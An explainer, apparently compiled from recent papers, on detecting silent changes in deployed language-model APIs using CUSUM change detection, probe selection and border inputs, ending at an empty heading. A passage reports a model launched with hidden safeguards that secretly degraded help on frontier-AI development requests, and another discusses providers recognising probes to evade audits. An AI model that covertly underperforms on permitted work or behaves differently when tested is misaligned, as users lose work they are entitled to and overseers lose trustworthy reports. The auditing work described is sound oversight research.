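# Choosing which probe inputs to send to a deployed model so that a change in its behaviour is detected sooner

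## Monitoring a deployed model with a limited number of queries

Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics concerned with detecting a change in a process from observations that arrive one at a time. The observer wants an alarm soon after the change and few alarms before it, but improving one worsens the other. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces the subject to Walter Shewhart's control charts and to the cumulative sum that E. S. Page proposed in 1954, both meant for spotting faults in a production process. In a more recent version, called controlled sensing or bandit change detection, the observer also decides what to measure next, because measuring everything all the time would take too many resources.

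A language model that somebody else runs presents much the same problem. Users send text and get text back, and the company running the model can alter it without telling them. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, recall that in 2025 the chatbot Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) on three occasions. In the same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone caught them, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. Smaller changes seem to be routine. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints (each a single model served by a single provider) every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, but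 had no way to confirm them. When they asked four companies about earlier cases, two did not answer and two declined to give details.

The auditor is the person who checks the model from outside, and the provider is the company that runs it. The auditor has a pool of probes, which are inputs sent only to find out whether the model still behaves as before. At each step, the auditor chooses a probe, sends it, reads the reply, and either raises an alarm or continues. The policy is the rule for choosing the next probe based on the observations so far. Before the model's behaviour changes, the replies to each probe follow that probe's baseline distribution. Starting at an unknown time, called the changepoint, the replies to at least some probes follow a different distribution.

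In their live test, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues sent five prompts to each endpoint every day, three times each, for a total of fifteen daily queries per endpoint. Cost does not always require so few queries. When the reply is a single token (a word or a piece of one), they estimate that even hourly monitoring costs about 52 US cents per endpoint per year. Longer replies cost more. DailyBench, which ran benchmark questions on five models four times a day, cost five dollars a day and stopped after 40 days. An auditor who has to cover hundreds of endpoints, or behaviours that show only in long answers, has to limit the number of queries.

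### What the auditor can see

In the most restricted case, the auditor sees only the tokens of the reply. If the model answers "A" once, the auditor can't tell how likely it was to answer "B".

Some providers also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens, so one reply reveals much of the output distribution. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, Chauvin and colleagues got them from 164 of the 710 endpoints that answered (23%). Log-probabilities still fluctuate between identical requests, partly because the other requests in a server's batch affect the arithmetic, so the auditor must still compare distributions. Providers can also restrict access. In September 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests for fewer than 16 output tokens on GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which made the cheapest probes impossible there.

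An auditor is best placed with a trusted copy of the model, which is feasible for open-weight models because anyone can download their parameters. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the auditor can draw any number of reference replies from such a copy, with their probabilities, while the provider charges for every call and returns one reply per call. *Betting against the simulator* (Bortolato, 2026) assumes a copy that gives replies without probabilities.

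A trusted copy of the model affects what an auditor can detect as well as the cost of monitoring. With a copy, the auditor can check whether the provider serves the model it advertises. Without one, the auditor has to use earlier replies from the same endpoint as the baseline (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues collected 50 per prompt) and cannot detect a substitution made before those replies were collected.

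### Why one before-and-after test is not enough

Most work on this problem compares two samples of a model's replies. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues collect replies at two stages and test the hypothesis that the model is the same at both. Zhu and colleagues send a fixed number of prompts and reject equality if the p-value falls below 0.05. This approach is fine for a single comparison.

False alarms accumulate when an auditor repeats a test every day. A test with a 5% false-positive rate, run on fresh replies each day, produces a false alarm every 20 days on average and has a 99% chance of producing at least one within 100 days. Pooling all the replies so far and retesting after each new one does not solve this problem. When Bortolato recomputed a t-test after each of 300 participant-days in simulated insulin-dosing trials, the test raised a false alarm in 46% of the trials in which nothing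 was wrong.

The natural fix is a stricter threshold. For their hourly log-probability data, Chauvin and colleagues compared adjacent windows of 24 replies and reported a change when the difference exceeded its running mean by 12 standard deviations and also passed a fixed minimum. This rule probably keeps false alarms rare, but they don't report its false-alarm rate, and they suggest exploring Page's cumulative sum as an alternative. The live study with fifteen queries a day counted a change only if the score stayed on one side of a threshold for at least four days and then on the other side for at least four more. It found eight changed endpoints, one of which is directly confirmed by a provider's public changelog. This rule is reasonable for analysing a finished record, but it would add four days to every detection delay if used as an alarm. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential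 (Quickest) Change Detection*, draw the same distinction between retrospective detection, which locates changes in data already collected, and sequential detection, which has to decide as the data arrive.

Some tests allow the results to be checked after every reply. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes one based on an e-process, which tracks the running wealth from fair bets against "no change". When a smaller model of the same family answered 30% of the queries, the test stopped after about 28 queries on average, and it gave a false alarm in 0.45% of streams without a substitution. In that experiment, the substitution was present from the first query. If a change occurs partway through the record, an unknown number of replies come before it, and in a plain running total they offset the evidence of the change. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*,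 Xie (2026) argues for treating the monitoring of deployed models as a changepoint problem from the start, with an alarm rule that controls false alarms over the whole stream.

### Likelihood ratios, information and the CUSUM

Take a probe to which the model replies A half of the time before the change and 90% of the time after it. Every other reply counts as B. The likelihood ratio of a reply is its probability after the change divided by its probability before: 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for an A and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for a B. Logarithms turn products of these ratios into sums, so the auditor works with

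$$\ell(x)=\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)},$$

where $f_0$ is the baseline and $f_1$ the distribution after the change. An A scores +0.588 and a B scores −1.609. One B therefore cancels nearly three As.

The average score per reply after the change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

$$D(f_1\|f_0)=\sum_x f_1(x)\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}=0.9\times 0.588-0.1\times 1.609=0.368.$$

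This number, in nats because the logarithms are natural, is the probe's information per query. It measures how sensitive the probe is to this particular change. Before the change, the average score is negative, here −0.511. In general it equals $-D(f_0\|f_1)$, and because the divergence is not symmetric, the two figures differ in size as well as sign.

So a running total of the scores drifts down before the changepoint and up after it. Page's procedure, the CUSUM, exploits the turn. It keeps the total from falling below zero,

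$$W_n=\max\{0,\;W_{n-1}+\ell(X_n)\},\qquad W_0=0,$$

and raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$. The replies A, A, B, A, A give 0.59, 1.18, 0, 0.59 and 1.18: the B would have taken the sum to −0.43, and the reset brings it back to zero. The reset is more than a convenience. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that $W_n$ equals the largest total obtainable by starting the sum at any past reply, or by starting after the latest one, in which case it is zero. The auditor is in effect trying every possible changepoint at once and keeping the one that fits best, with a single number to store.

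### Measuring false alarms and delay

Even if the model never changes, the CUSUM will eventually cross any threshold by chance. The probability that a given alarm is false is also not well defined unless the auditor has a probability distribution for the changepoint. Statisticians therefore require a minimum mean time to false alarm, which is the average number of queries before an alarm if nothing ever changes. A CUSUM with threshold $b$ has a mean time to false alarm of at least $e^b$, so an auditor who wants at least 10,000 queries sets $b=\log 10{,}000\approx 9.2$. The fastest way for the CUSUM to reach this threshold from zero is sixteen As in a row, which an unchanged model produces on a given set of sixteen queries with probability 1 in 65,536.

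The requirement applies only to the average time to a false alarm. If the mean is exactly 10,000 queries, a false alarm still arrives within the first 1,000 roughly one time in ten. *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection* (Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama, 2021) instead fixes a horizon and bounds the probability of a false alarm before it. *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing* (Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides, 2023) points out that a procedure could satisfy this constraint by stopping just after the horizon without any evidence, and on paper it would have zero delay for every later change.

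Detection delay is the number of queries between the changepoint and the alarm. It depends on when the change comes and on where the sum happens to stand at that moment, so a single figure needs a convention. Gary Lorden supplied one in 1971, in what *Beyond boundaries* (2024) calls the first minimax theory of change detection. His measure takes the worst case twice over:

$$\sup_{\nu\ge 1}\;\operatorname{ess\,sup}\;\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(T-\nu)^+\,\big|\,X_1,\dots,X_{\nu-1}\big].$$

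Here $T$ is the time of the alarm, $\nu$ is the changepoint, and $\mathbb{E}_\nu$ is the expectation over the replies when the change comes at $\nu$. The superscript plus sets negative delays to zero. The inner "ess sup" is the worst case over histories of replies before the change, and the outer supremum is the worst case over changepoints. For the CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the sum at zero, so its worst-case delay equals its average delay when the change comes at the start. Lorden proved that no procedure does better than the CUSUM in the limit of rare false alarms, and George Moustakides later proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure.

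After the change, the sum rises by an average of $D(f_1\|f_0)$ per query, so the delay in queries is roughly the threshold divided by $D(f_1\|f_0)$. For the probe that moves from 50% to 90%, the delay is 9.2/0.368, or about 25 queries. A probe that moves only from 50% to 55% provides 0.0050 nats per query and needs about 1,840 queries.

| Share of A replies | Information per query | Delay in queries | Delay at 15 queries a day | Delay if false alarms are ten times rarer |
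|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 90% | 0.368 nats | 25 | under 2 days | 31 queries |
| 50% → 55% | 0.0050 nats | 1,840 | about 4 months | 2,300 queries |

The delays are first-order approximations, which become accurate as the threshold grows. For small shifts, the information falls with the square of the shift, so halving the shift roughly quadruples the delay. With a good probe, reducing false alarms tenfold adds only six queries to the delay, because the threshold grows with the logarithm of the required protection against them.

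That reduction may be worthwhile. At fifteen queries a day, 10,000 queries last 667 days, which allows about 0.55 false alarms a year on each endpoint. With 0.86 suspected real changes a year, nearly two in five alarms could be false even if the auditor caught every change.

In the same example, testing each day's replies separately is adequate for detecting large changes, but small ones call for a running sum. Suppose the auditor judges each day's fifteen replies without reference to earlier days, as in a Shewhart chart. The loosest such rule that meets the 10,000-query requirement raises an alarm at fourteen or more As. It takes an average of about 27 queries to detect the shift to 90%, almost as few as the CUSUM, but nearly 8,900, or more than a year and a half of testing, to detect the shift to 55%.

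This assumes that the auditor knows $f_1$, which is a strong assumption. A CUSUM built for a shift to 90% drifts upwards only if the true share of As exceeds about 73%. If the share rises to 55%, or falls to 10%, the sum tends to keep falling and any alarm is due to chance. The usual remedy, which also goes back to Lorden, is to estimate the new distribution from the replies at each step and use that estimate in the ratio. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that, in the limit of rare false alarms, this achieves the same delay as when $f_1$ is known, but the simple recursion is lost.

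### Choosing the next probe

So far the auditor has had one probe. With a pool of probes, the auditor must also choose which one to send with each query. The standard model for this kind of choice is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts, learns about a machine only by playing it, and wants to win as much as possible in total. Playing a machine to learn its average payout is called exploration, and returning to the one that has paid best so far is called exploitation. The auditor explores by sending probes whose sensitivity to the present change is unknown, and exploits by repeating those that look most sensitive.

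Gopalan and colleagues use "bandit" broadly, for any adaptive sampling that gives only partial information. Their standard example is a steerable sensor that can watch only a few places closely at a time and misses what happens elsewhere. An auditor with a limited number of queries can likewise miss changes on probes that aren't being sent. Suppose that a change moves one probe in a hundred from 50% to 90% and leaves the rest alone. An auditor who sends only one probe would most likely never notice. One who rotates through the pool collects one useful reply per hundred queries and needs about 2,500 queries to detect the change, which takes more than five months at fifteen a day.

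Choosing probes resembles choosing which slot machine to play, but the goal is different. Bandit algorithms minimise cumulative regret, the gap between what the best machine would have paid and what the gambler actually collected. Change detection aims for the smallest average delay subject to a limit on false alarms, as Zhang and Mei (2020) put it in *Bandit Change-Point Detection for Real-Time Monitoring High-Dimensional Data Under Sampling Control*. Veeravalli and colleagues state this formally. A procedure consists of a policy for choosing probes and a rule for when to stop and raise an alarm. The auditor wants the procedure with the smallest worst-case delay among all those whose mean time to false alarm is at least $\gamma$. The most informative probe in the pool determines a lower bound on that delay. A reply is useful only insofar as it brings a justified alarm nearer.

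The auditor's task is also harder than the gambler's because the gambler learns something about a slot machine's payout from every play. Before the changepoint, every probe just returns its baseline, so even a thousand queries can't show which probe will respond to a later change. The auditor can still identify some sensitive prompts in advance, because when the model is nearly tied between two replies, almost any change to it can alter the result. The auditor has to learn anything else about the probes after the changepoint, from the same few dozen queries that are supposed to raise the alarm.

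## What counts as a behavioural change

The CUSUM compares replies with a baseline, so the auditor has to decide in advance what must stay the same. The null hypothesis is that this has not changed, and an alarm is evidence against it. Auditors of language models use three null hypotheses, and a probe that suits one can be nearly useless for testing another.

The strictest hypothesis of no change is that the weights (the model's learned parameters) and the serving system are the same as before. The serving system includes the hardware, the numerical precision, the inference software and any hidden system prompt. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes an endpoint that still carries the label gpt-4o-2024-08-06, although its configuration may differ from the one that was evaluated. An auditor who sees only the replies can refute this hypothesis but never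 prove it. The auditor therefore wants inputs that react to the smallest disturbance, almost regardless of their topic. One example is a border input, for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the reply.

A weaker hypothesis is that the replies follow the same distribution, whatever produces them. For each prompt, Zhu and colleagues rank one reply from the provider among many from the reference copy. If the two models match, the ranks spread evenly. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites Gao and colleagues, who compared samples of text and found that a third of the Llama endpoints they audited deviated from the reference weights. Such a test detects a difference in the text, which could come from a changed serving system rather than different weights. Probes for this hypothesis have to cover many kinds of request, because two models can have the same distribution of replies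 to one prompt and different distributions for another.

Requiring equality with a single reference distribution may also be too strict. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that an honest provider of an open-weight model chooses its own temperature (the setting for how random the replies are), system prompt and software, usually without documenting them. The paper's null hypothesis is therefore composite, meaning that it covers a set of acceptable distributions.

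The third hypothesis concerns only whether a measured behaviour, such as toxicity or accuracy, stays within a tolerance. Its probes must elicit that behaviour, so a prompt that produces sometimes one spelling of a word and sometimes another is no use for measuring toxicity.

Identical weights on an identical serving system give identical reply distributions, apart from noise in the serving system, and identical distributions give identical scores. But different distributions can also give the same score, and different weights or serving systems can give the same distribution. NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, screened 2,336 exam questions and kept 78 that Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. As a check, the blogger then swapped in the older Opus 5. The replies became about 23% shorter in tokens, but accuracy fell by only 3.8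 percentage points, give or take 6.3, which was too little to tell the models apart, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the change.

### Testing a behaviour with a tolerance

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a sequential test for measured behaviours. Each prompt goes to both the original model and the current one, and a scoring function gives each reply a number between 0 and 1. A small neural network $\phi$, trained only on earlier scores, bets on how the next pair will differ. The auditor's wealth starts at 1, and each pair multiplies it by

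$$S_t=\frac{1+\phi(b_t)-\phi(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}},$$

where $b_t$ is the original model's score and $b'_t$ the current model's. The auditor declares a change when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% error rate.

The tolerance $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable gap between the average values of $\phi$ on the two sets of scores, where $\phi$ can be any network in a permitted class. If the true gap is no larger than $\epsilon$, the numerator averages at most $1+\epsilon$, which never exceeds $e^\epsilon$, so no bet is profitable on average. The wealth process is then an e-process, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the auditor checks. With $\epsilon=0$, any difference in the scores counts as a behavioural change.

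A tolerance in these units is hard to interpret by itself, so Richter and colleagues based it on changes an auditor might consider harmless. For toxicity, they used the distance between Llama 3 8B and the same model with different sampling settings, which was 0.0038. For translation, they used the distance between plain prompts and prompts that include worked examples, which was about 0.0072.

The first toxicity study used three open-weight models fine-tuned to remove their safety training, with ten altered versions of each. With zero tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, and versions further away took fewer prompts to detect. False positives stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. The next experiment used five models, each made by training Llama 3 on a different group of unrelated tasks. At low tolerances,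 the test detected all five in every run of 4,000 prompts. As the tolerance rose towards a model's true distance from the original, detection became rarer, as it should.

The translation study compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, on translation from English to Spanish and French. The test found a difference after 100 prompts in nearly all of the 32 runs.

At fifteen queries a day, 100 prompts take a week and 2,000 take more than four months. These figures are not detection delays, because the difference was present from the first prompt. The prompts came in a fixed stream, and Richter and colleagues leave selecting more informative ones to future work. They also warn that the test is not designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors, which only a particular trigger activates.

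### The shape of a change

The basic CUSUM is designed for abrupt changes, but real changes can be slower. If the share of As in the running example climbs from 50% by one percentage point a day, the CUSUM built for a shift to 90% tends to rise only once the share passes 73%, more than three weeks later. An auditor who compares each day with the day before does worse, since neighbouring days differ by only a point on average. To detect slow changes, the auditor should therefore compare each day with a fixed baseline.

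While an intermittent fault is active, the same CUSUM gains an average of 0.368 per query. When the fault stops, the sum falls by an average of 0.511 per query until it reaches zero. An episode of 25 queries is about long enough to raise an alarm, but after a shorter one the sum soon loses what it gained. If the auditor spaces fifteen queries evenly over a day, fewer than one on average will fall within a fault that lasts an hour.

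Other changes affect only one topic. Claude Fable 5 had a deliberate restriction like this at its launch in June 2026. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, Anthropic's report on the model and its tests. The card described hidden safeguards that would make the model less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, an estimated 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic withdrew the policy after researchers protested. Its *System Card* (2026), revised two days after publication, describes a visible replacement in which the apps pass such requests to an Opus model and tell the user, while the API by default blocks them and returns a reason. A random sample of ordinary requests would have triggered the original safeguards about once in 3,300 queries, whereas a question about pretraining pipelines might have triggered them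 every time.

A fault can also affect a share of requests regardless of their content, for instance when only some of the servers are faulty. The auditor cannot raise that share by choosing different probe inputs.

### The Claude faults of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults that changed Claude's behaviour. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for a longer context window. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Engineers deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September. A misconfiguration on 25 August began corrupting output on some servers, so that Thai or Chinese characters could appear in answers to English questions. At about the same time, a code change exposed a compiler bug that sometimes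 dropped the most probable token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Users complained from early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The distribution of replies had therefore changed without a clear change in the measured scores. The rate of misrouting also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

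Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three changes that made Claude Code worse, each affecting different traffic on a different schedule. One lowered the default reasoning effort, another repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and the third added an instruction to be brief. The API was unaffected, so an auditor who sent probes there would have found nothing. Single-question probes sent through Claude Code would still have missed the fault in idle sessions.

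Auditors disagree about whether a cut in reasoning effort counts as a behavioural change. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* excludes such cuts from its targets because they bring no extra profit to a gateway that bills by the token. That argument doesn't apply to flat-rate subscriptions, where shorter reasoning saves the provider money. Counting output tokens may be a better way to detect such a cut than marking answers. When NinjaHawk lowered the effort for Opus 5.5 from high to medium, accuracy fell by 4.2 ± 3.9 points, while output tokens fell by 26%.

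### How dilution slows detection

Take again the probe whose share of As rises from 50% to 90%. If a fault reaches a random share $s$ of requests, the auditor sees the mixture

$$f_s=(1-s)f_0+s f_1.$$

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* uses the term dilution for mixtures of this kind. With $s$ at 16%, the share of As rises only to 56.4%.

| Requests affected | Share of A replies | Information per query | Delay in queries | Delay at 15 queries a day |
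|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 0.368 nats | 25 | under 2 days |
| 16% | 56.4% | 0.0082 nats | 1,120 | about 75 days |
| 0.8% | 50.3% | 0.00002 nats | 450,000 | about 82 years |

At 16%, the fault reaches about a sixth of the requests, but the information falls by a factor of 45. Fewer replies depart from the baseline, and each reply is also weaker evidence, since even the faulty service mostly answers normally. An A now scores 0.120 instead of 0.588, and a B scores −0.137 instead of −1.609. Both effects are roughly proportional to $s$, so together they reduce the information roughly with its square. For small $s$,

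$$D(f_s\|f_0)\approx\frac{s^2}{2}\sum_x\frac{(f_1(x)-f_0(x))^2}{f_0(x)},$$

which comes to $0.32\,s^2$ for this probe. The expansion has no term proportional to $s$ because every additional A replaces a B, and to first order the two contributions cancel.

The delay of 1,120 queries is optimistic for the Claude case. It assumes a CUSUM built for a shift to 56.4%, since the statistic of one built for a shift to 90% would tend to fall. It also assumes that the 16% share persisted, but that was the share in the worst hour. At fifteen queries a day, an auditor would have sent only about 450 queries between the start of the routing error and the fix.

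The calculation also assumes that probes are independent of each other. Anthropic describes its routing as "sticky", meaning that after one request had gone to the wrong server, follow-ups tended to go there too. If an auditor's probes were routed the same way, the auditor would either see nearly the full shift and need about 25 queries, or see no shift. Spreading probes over separate sessions or accounts would make it less likely that the auditor sees no shift.

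Dilution is much less damaging when the fault produces replies that the healthy model almost never gives. Suppose that stray Thai characters appear in one reply in a million before the change and in a tenth of affected replies after it. If the fault affects 16% of requests, 1.6% of all replies will contain these characters. A single such reply scores 9.7, which is enough to raise the alarm. The first one arrives after about 63 queries on average, compared with ten if every request were affected, so the delay grows only in proportion to the dilution. Anthropic has since added checks for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

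A change confined to a topic is also easier to detect than one that affects requests at random. If the change affects one probe in a hundred, an auditor who rotates through the pool needs about 2,500 queries to detect it, because the replies to that probe can be tallied separately. If the same shift affects one request in a hundred at random, detection takes about 290,000 queries. A good policy could avoid most of the delay in the first case by finding the sensitive probe. In the second case, the change affects every probe equally often, so the auditor can gain only by favouring probes on which the fault would show up as rare replies.

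### Drift, tampering and the meaning of an alarm

Drift is a change, accidental or deliberate, that the provider makes without trying to hide it from tests. Tampering is always deliberate and may be concealed. The Claude faults were drift, and so was the cut in reasoning effort, which Anthropic intended but announced inside the product.

With drift, the auditor can generally expect probes to be treated like similar requests from users. A tampering provider may recognise the probes and treat them differently, and can also choose what share of replies to change. *API-TAIL* considers an endpoint that bills every request as one model but answers some with a cheaper one, and treats small shares as the hard and economically relevant case. Halving the share of substituted replies halves the provider's savings but roughly quadruples the number of queries the auditor needs.

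However, the intent behind a change is a poor guide to its harm. Among the Llama 3 variants that Richter and colleagues tested for toxicity, the most toxic was a model tuned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. It was more toxic than the variant that somebody had deliberately made less likely to refuse.

An alarm also doesn't identify the cause of the change. A compiler bug, a new system prompt and a cheaper model can all push the same CUSUM over its threshold. Xie lists the retrieval system, the tools and the refusal policy as other possible sources, and treats an alarm as a reason to recalibrate, have a human review the system or suspend a feature. The change may even be an improvement. In the translation study, the test flagged a model that averaged 0.297 on a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 0.168 for the original.

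After an alarm, the auditor has to send probes that measure the behaviour of interest to find out whether the change matters. The probes that raised the alarm may also need replacing. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) notes that a change can alter which inputs put a model on the border between different outputs, so border inputs tailored to one endpoint may have to be found again. Its system avoids this by sending every endpoint the same general prompts before and after a change.

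## What makes a probe sensitive

The information per query depends on both the probe and the change, because it compares the model's replies to the probe before and after the change. A probe that exposes one change can therefore be useless for the next. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked successive versions of two model families 2,000 questions from the MMLU-Pro exam, ten times each. Llama got worse at physics between versions 3 and 3.1, while Qwen got worse at law between versions 2.5 and 3.

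Most of the questions would have made poor probes for either upgrade: 79% showed no reliable change for Llama, and 72% for Qwen. The models got over half of the questions right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. Among the rest, the median shift was large, at 50 percentage points for Llama and 90 for Qwen. A question that goes from 25% correct to 75% gives 0.55 nats per query, enough for an alarm after about 17 queries. But for Llama, 34% of the questions in this group improved and 28% got worse, and overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. An auditor who watches the average would therefore miss most of the changes. Tallying each question separately would reveal them, but the auditor can't know in advance which questions will change.

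Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues took a different route and worked out what a probe would need in order to respond to almost any change.

### Signal, noise and temperature

Suppose that the provider moves the model's weights from $\theta$ to $\theta+\epsilon h$, where $h$ is the direction of the change (a vector of length one) and $\epsilon$ is its size. Let $\mathbf p_0$ be the baseline probabilities of the first token of the reply, leaving one token out because the probabilities sum to one. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of these probabilities with respect to the weights, so a small change shifts them by about $\epsilon Jh$. That shift is the signal. The noise comes from sampling, because the auditor sees one token at a time, and its covariance matrix is $F(\mathbf p_0)=\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf p_0)-\mathbf p_0\mathbf p_0^\top$. The signal-to-noise ratio combines the two:

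$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)=h^\top J^\top F(\mathbf p_0)^{-1}J\,h.$$

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues prove that, for small changes and many replies, the error rate of the best possible test depends on the probe only through this number. It also fixes the information per query, which for small $\epsilon$ is approximately

$$D(f_1\|f_0)\approx\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\mathrm{SNR}^2(h).$$

Doubling a probe's signal-to-noise ratio therefore cuts the detection delay to a quarter. The formula also depends on the direction $h$ of the change, so the same probe can be more sensitive to some changes than to others.

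The auditor knows neither $J$ nor $h$, but can often set the temperature. A language model gives each token a score, the logit, then divides all the logits by the temperature $\tau$ and turns them into probabilities. Writing $J_z$ for the derivatives of the logits, and $\Sigma$ for the same covariance matrix with every token included, the ratio becomes

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)=\frac{1}{\tau^2}\,h^\top J_z^\top\,\Sigma(\mathbf p^{(\tau)})\,J_z\,h.$$

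The part after $1/\tau^2$ is the variance of the logit shifts across tokens, with each token weighted by its probability. If the change raises every logit equally, the variance is zero and the replies stay the same. If it shifts only the logits of tokens that the model almost never produces, the variance is close to zero.

Lowering the temperature increases the factor $1/\tau^2$, but it also concentrates the probability on the top token, which shrinks the variance. With a single top token, the variance falls exponentially in $1/\tau$, faster than $1/\tau^2$ grows, so the ratio goes to zero. With a border input, a prompt for which two or more tokens tie for the top, the probability stays divided among them however low the temperature, so the variance approaches a positive value and the ratio grows without limit.

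The difference is already large at moderate temperatures. An example is a change that shifts the gap between the two leading logits by 0.1, tested with two probes. Before the change, these logits are equal on one probe and one unit apart on the other. The threshold is again 9.2, for a mean time to false alarm of at least 10,000 queries.

| Temperature | Tied tokens: information per query | Tied tokens: delay in queries | One unit apart: information per query | One unit apart: delay in queries |
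|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0012 nats | 7,400 | 0.0010 nats | 9,100 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 nats | 83 | 0.000045 nats | 200,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.69 nats | 13 | practically none | practically never |

At temperature 1 the tie hardly helps. At 0.01 it makes the difference between a day's queries and no detection at all.

The infinite limit is for the information divided by the square of the size of the change, and it means that arbitrarily small changes become detectable. The information in a single reply stays finite. For an even two-way tie, it is at most $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, as long as the model keeps to the same two tokens. The auditor still needs about 13 replies, and lowering the temperature further won't reduce that number.

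The theorem also has an exception for changes that move all the tied logits by the same amount. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues show that almost no direction $h$ has this property, so a random change of the weights avoids it with probability one. However, providers don't change weights at random, and the result only guarantees that the effect is not exactly zero. The effect could still be too small to detect above the noise in the serving system. A new system prompt, or a different model behind the same name, isn't a small step in the weights, so the case for using border inputs to detect such changes has to come from experiments.

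### How B3IT finds and uses border inputs

Exact ties between the top two tokens turned out to be common, although real-valued scores should never tie exactly. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues attribute the ties to rounding in low-precision arithmetic and to fluctuations between identical requests. In practice, a border input is a prompt for which the gap between the top two tokens is small enough for these disturbances to determine the reply.

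Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT) begins by searching for border inputs, which are prompts whose replies vary in their first token. The auditor sends very short prompts, typically a single token from the vocabularies of known models, at the lowest temperature the endpoint allows. Each prompt is sent up to three times and kept if the first token of the reply varies. Three draws reveal an even two-way tie between first tokens with probability 3/4. If a fraction $f$ of the candidates are such ties, and the auditor stops sampling a prompt once its replies differ, the search takes $4/f$ requests per border input with two draws and $4/f-2/3$ with three. The third draw saves less than one request per border input, and a fourth would reduce the total only if more than three quarters of the candidates were ties. Border inputs are easy to find, and the search takes fewer than 1,500 requests on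 most endpoints.

Next, the auditor sends each border input to the model 50 times to estimate a baseline for that input. At every later check, the auditor sends each input a few more times and compares the outputs with its baseline.

The simplest test checks only which tokens appear. If one of the two baseline tokens is missing, or a new one appears, the auditor declares a change. This test is good at catching the typical way a tie breaks, in which a small change makes the model choose one token every time, but it is prone to false alarms. Three new samples from an even tie all agree a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed. With five such prompts and an alarm for any mismatch, the false-alarm probability is $1-0.75^5$, or 76% per check.

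In their experiments, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues instead measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new token shares, and averaged it over the prompts. If two tokens are exactly tied and the baseline is exact, the distance is 1/6 when the three samples split two to one and 1/2 when they agree. The average over five prompts then reaches 1/2 only if the samples agree on all five, which happens in about one check in a thousand when the model is unchanged.

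These replies would also work well with a running statistic. Suppose all five ties collapse, with either token equally likely to win. After one day of three samples per prompt, the replies are $4^5=1{,}024$ times as likely under a collapse as under no change. After two days the ratio is $32^5$, or about 34 million. An alarm threshold of 10,000 would trigger the alarm on the second day, well before a rule that requires four days on the new side of the line. This estimate is a best case, because real ties are less even and a small change may break only some of them.

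Not every endpoint has border inputs. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues searched 131 inexpensive endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. Using up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 78% of the endpoints and at least five on 69%. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the first token wasn't visible. For others, the serving system seems to be the obstacle. In a related search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had dozens of border inputs on Anthropic's own API but none on Amazon Bedrock after nearly 15,000 requests.

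If auditors find ties by checking whether replies to identical requests vary, a provider that made its arithmetic fully reproducible would remove most border inputs, even unintentionally. An auditor could then treat any altered reply to a fixed prompt as proof of a change, but could no longer tell which prompts are close to a tie.

Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that the number of requests needed to find a border input approaches a limit as the temperature falls, but that many endpoints depart from this limit at exactly zero. Special handling of temperature zero probably contributes, though he finds the jump larger than it should be. Searching slightly above zero finds border inputs on more endpoints, but those inputs are less selective.

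### Testing sensitivity on known changes

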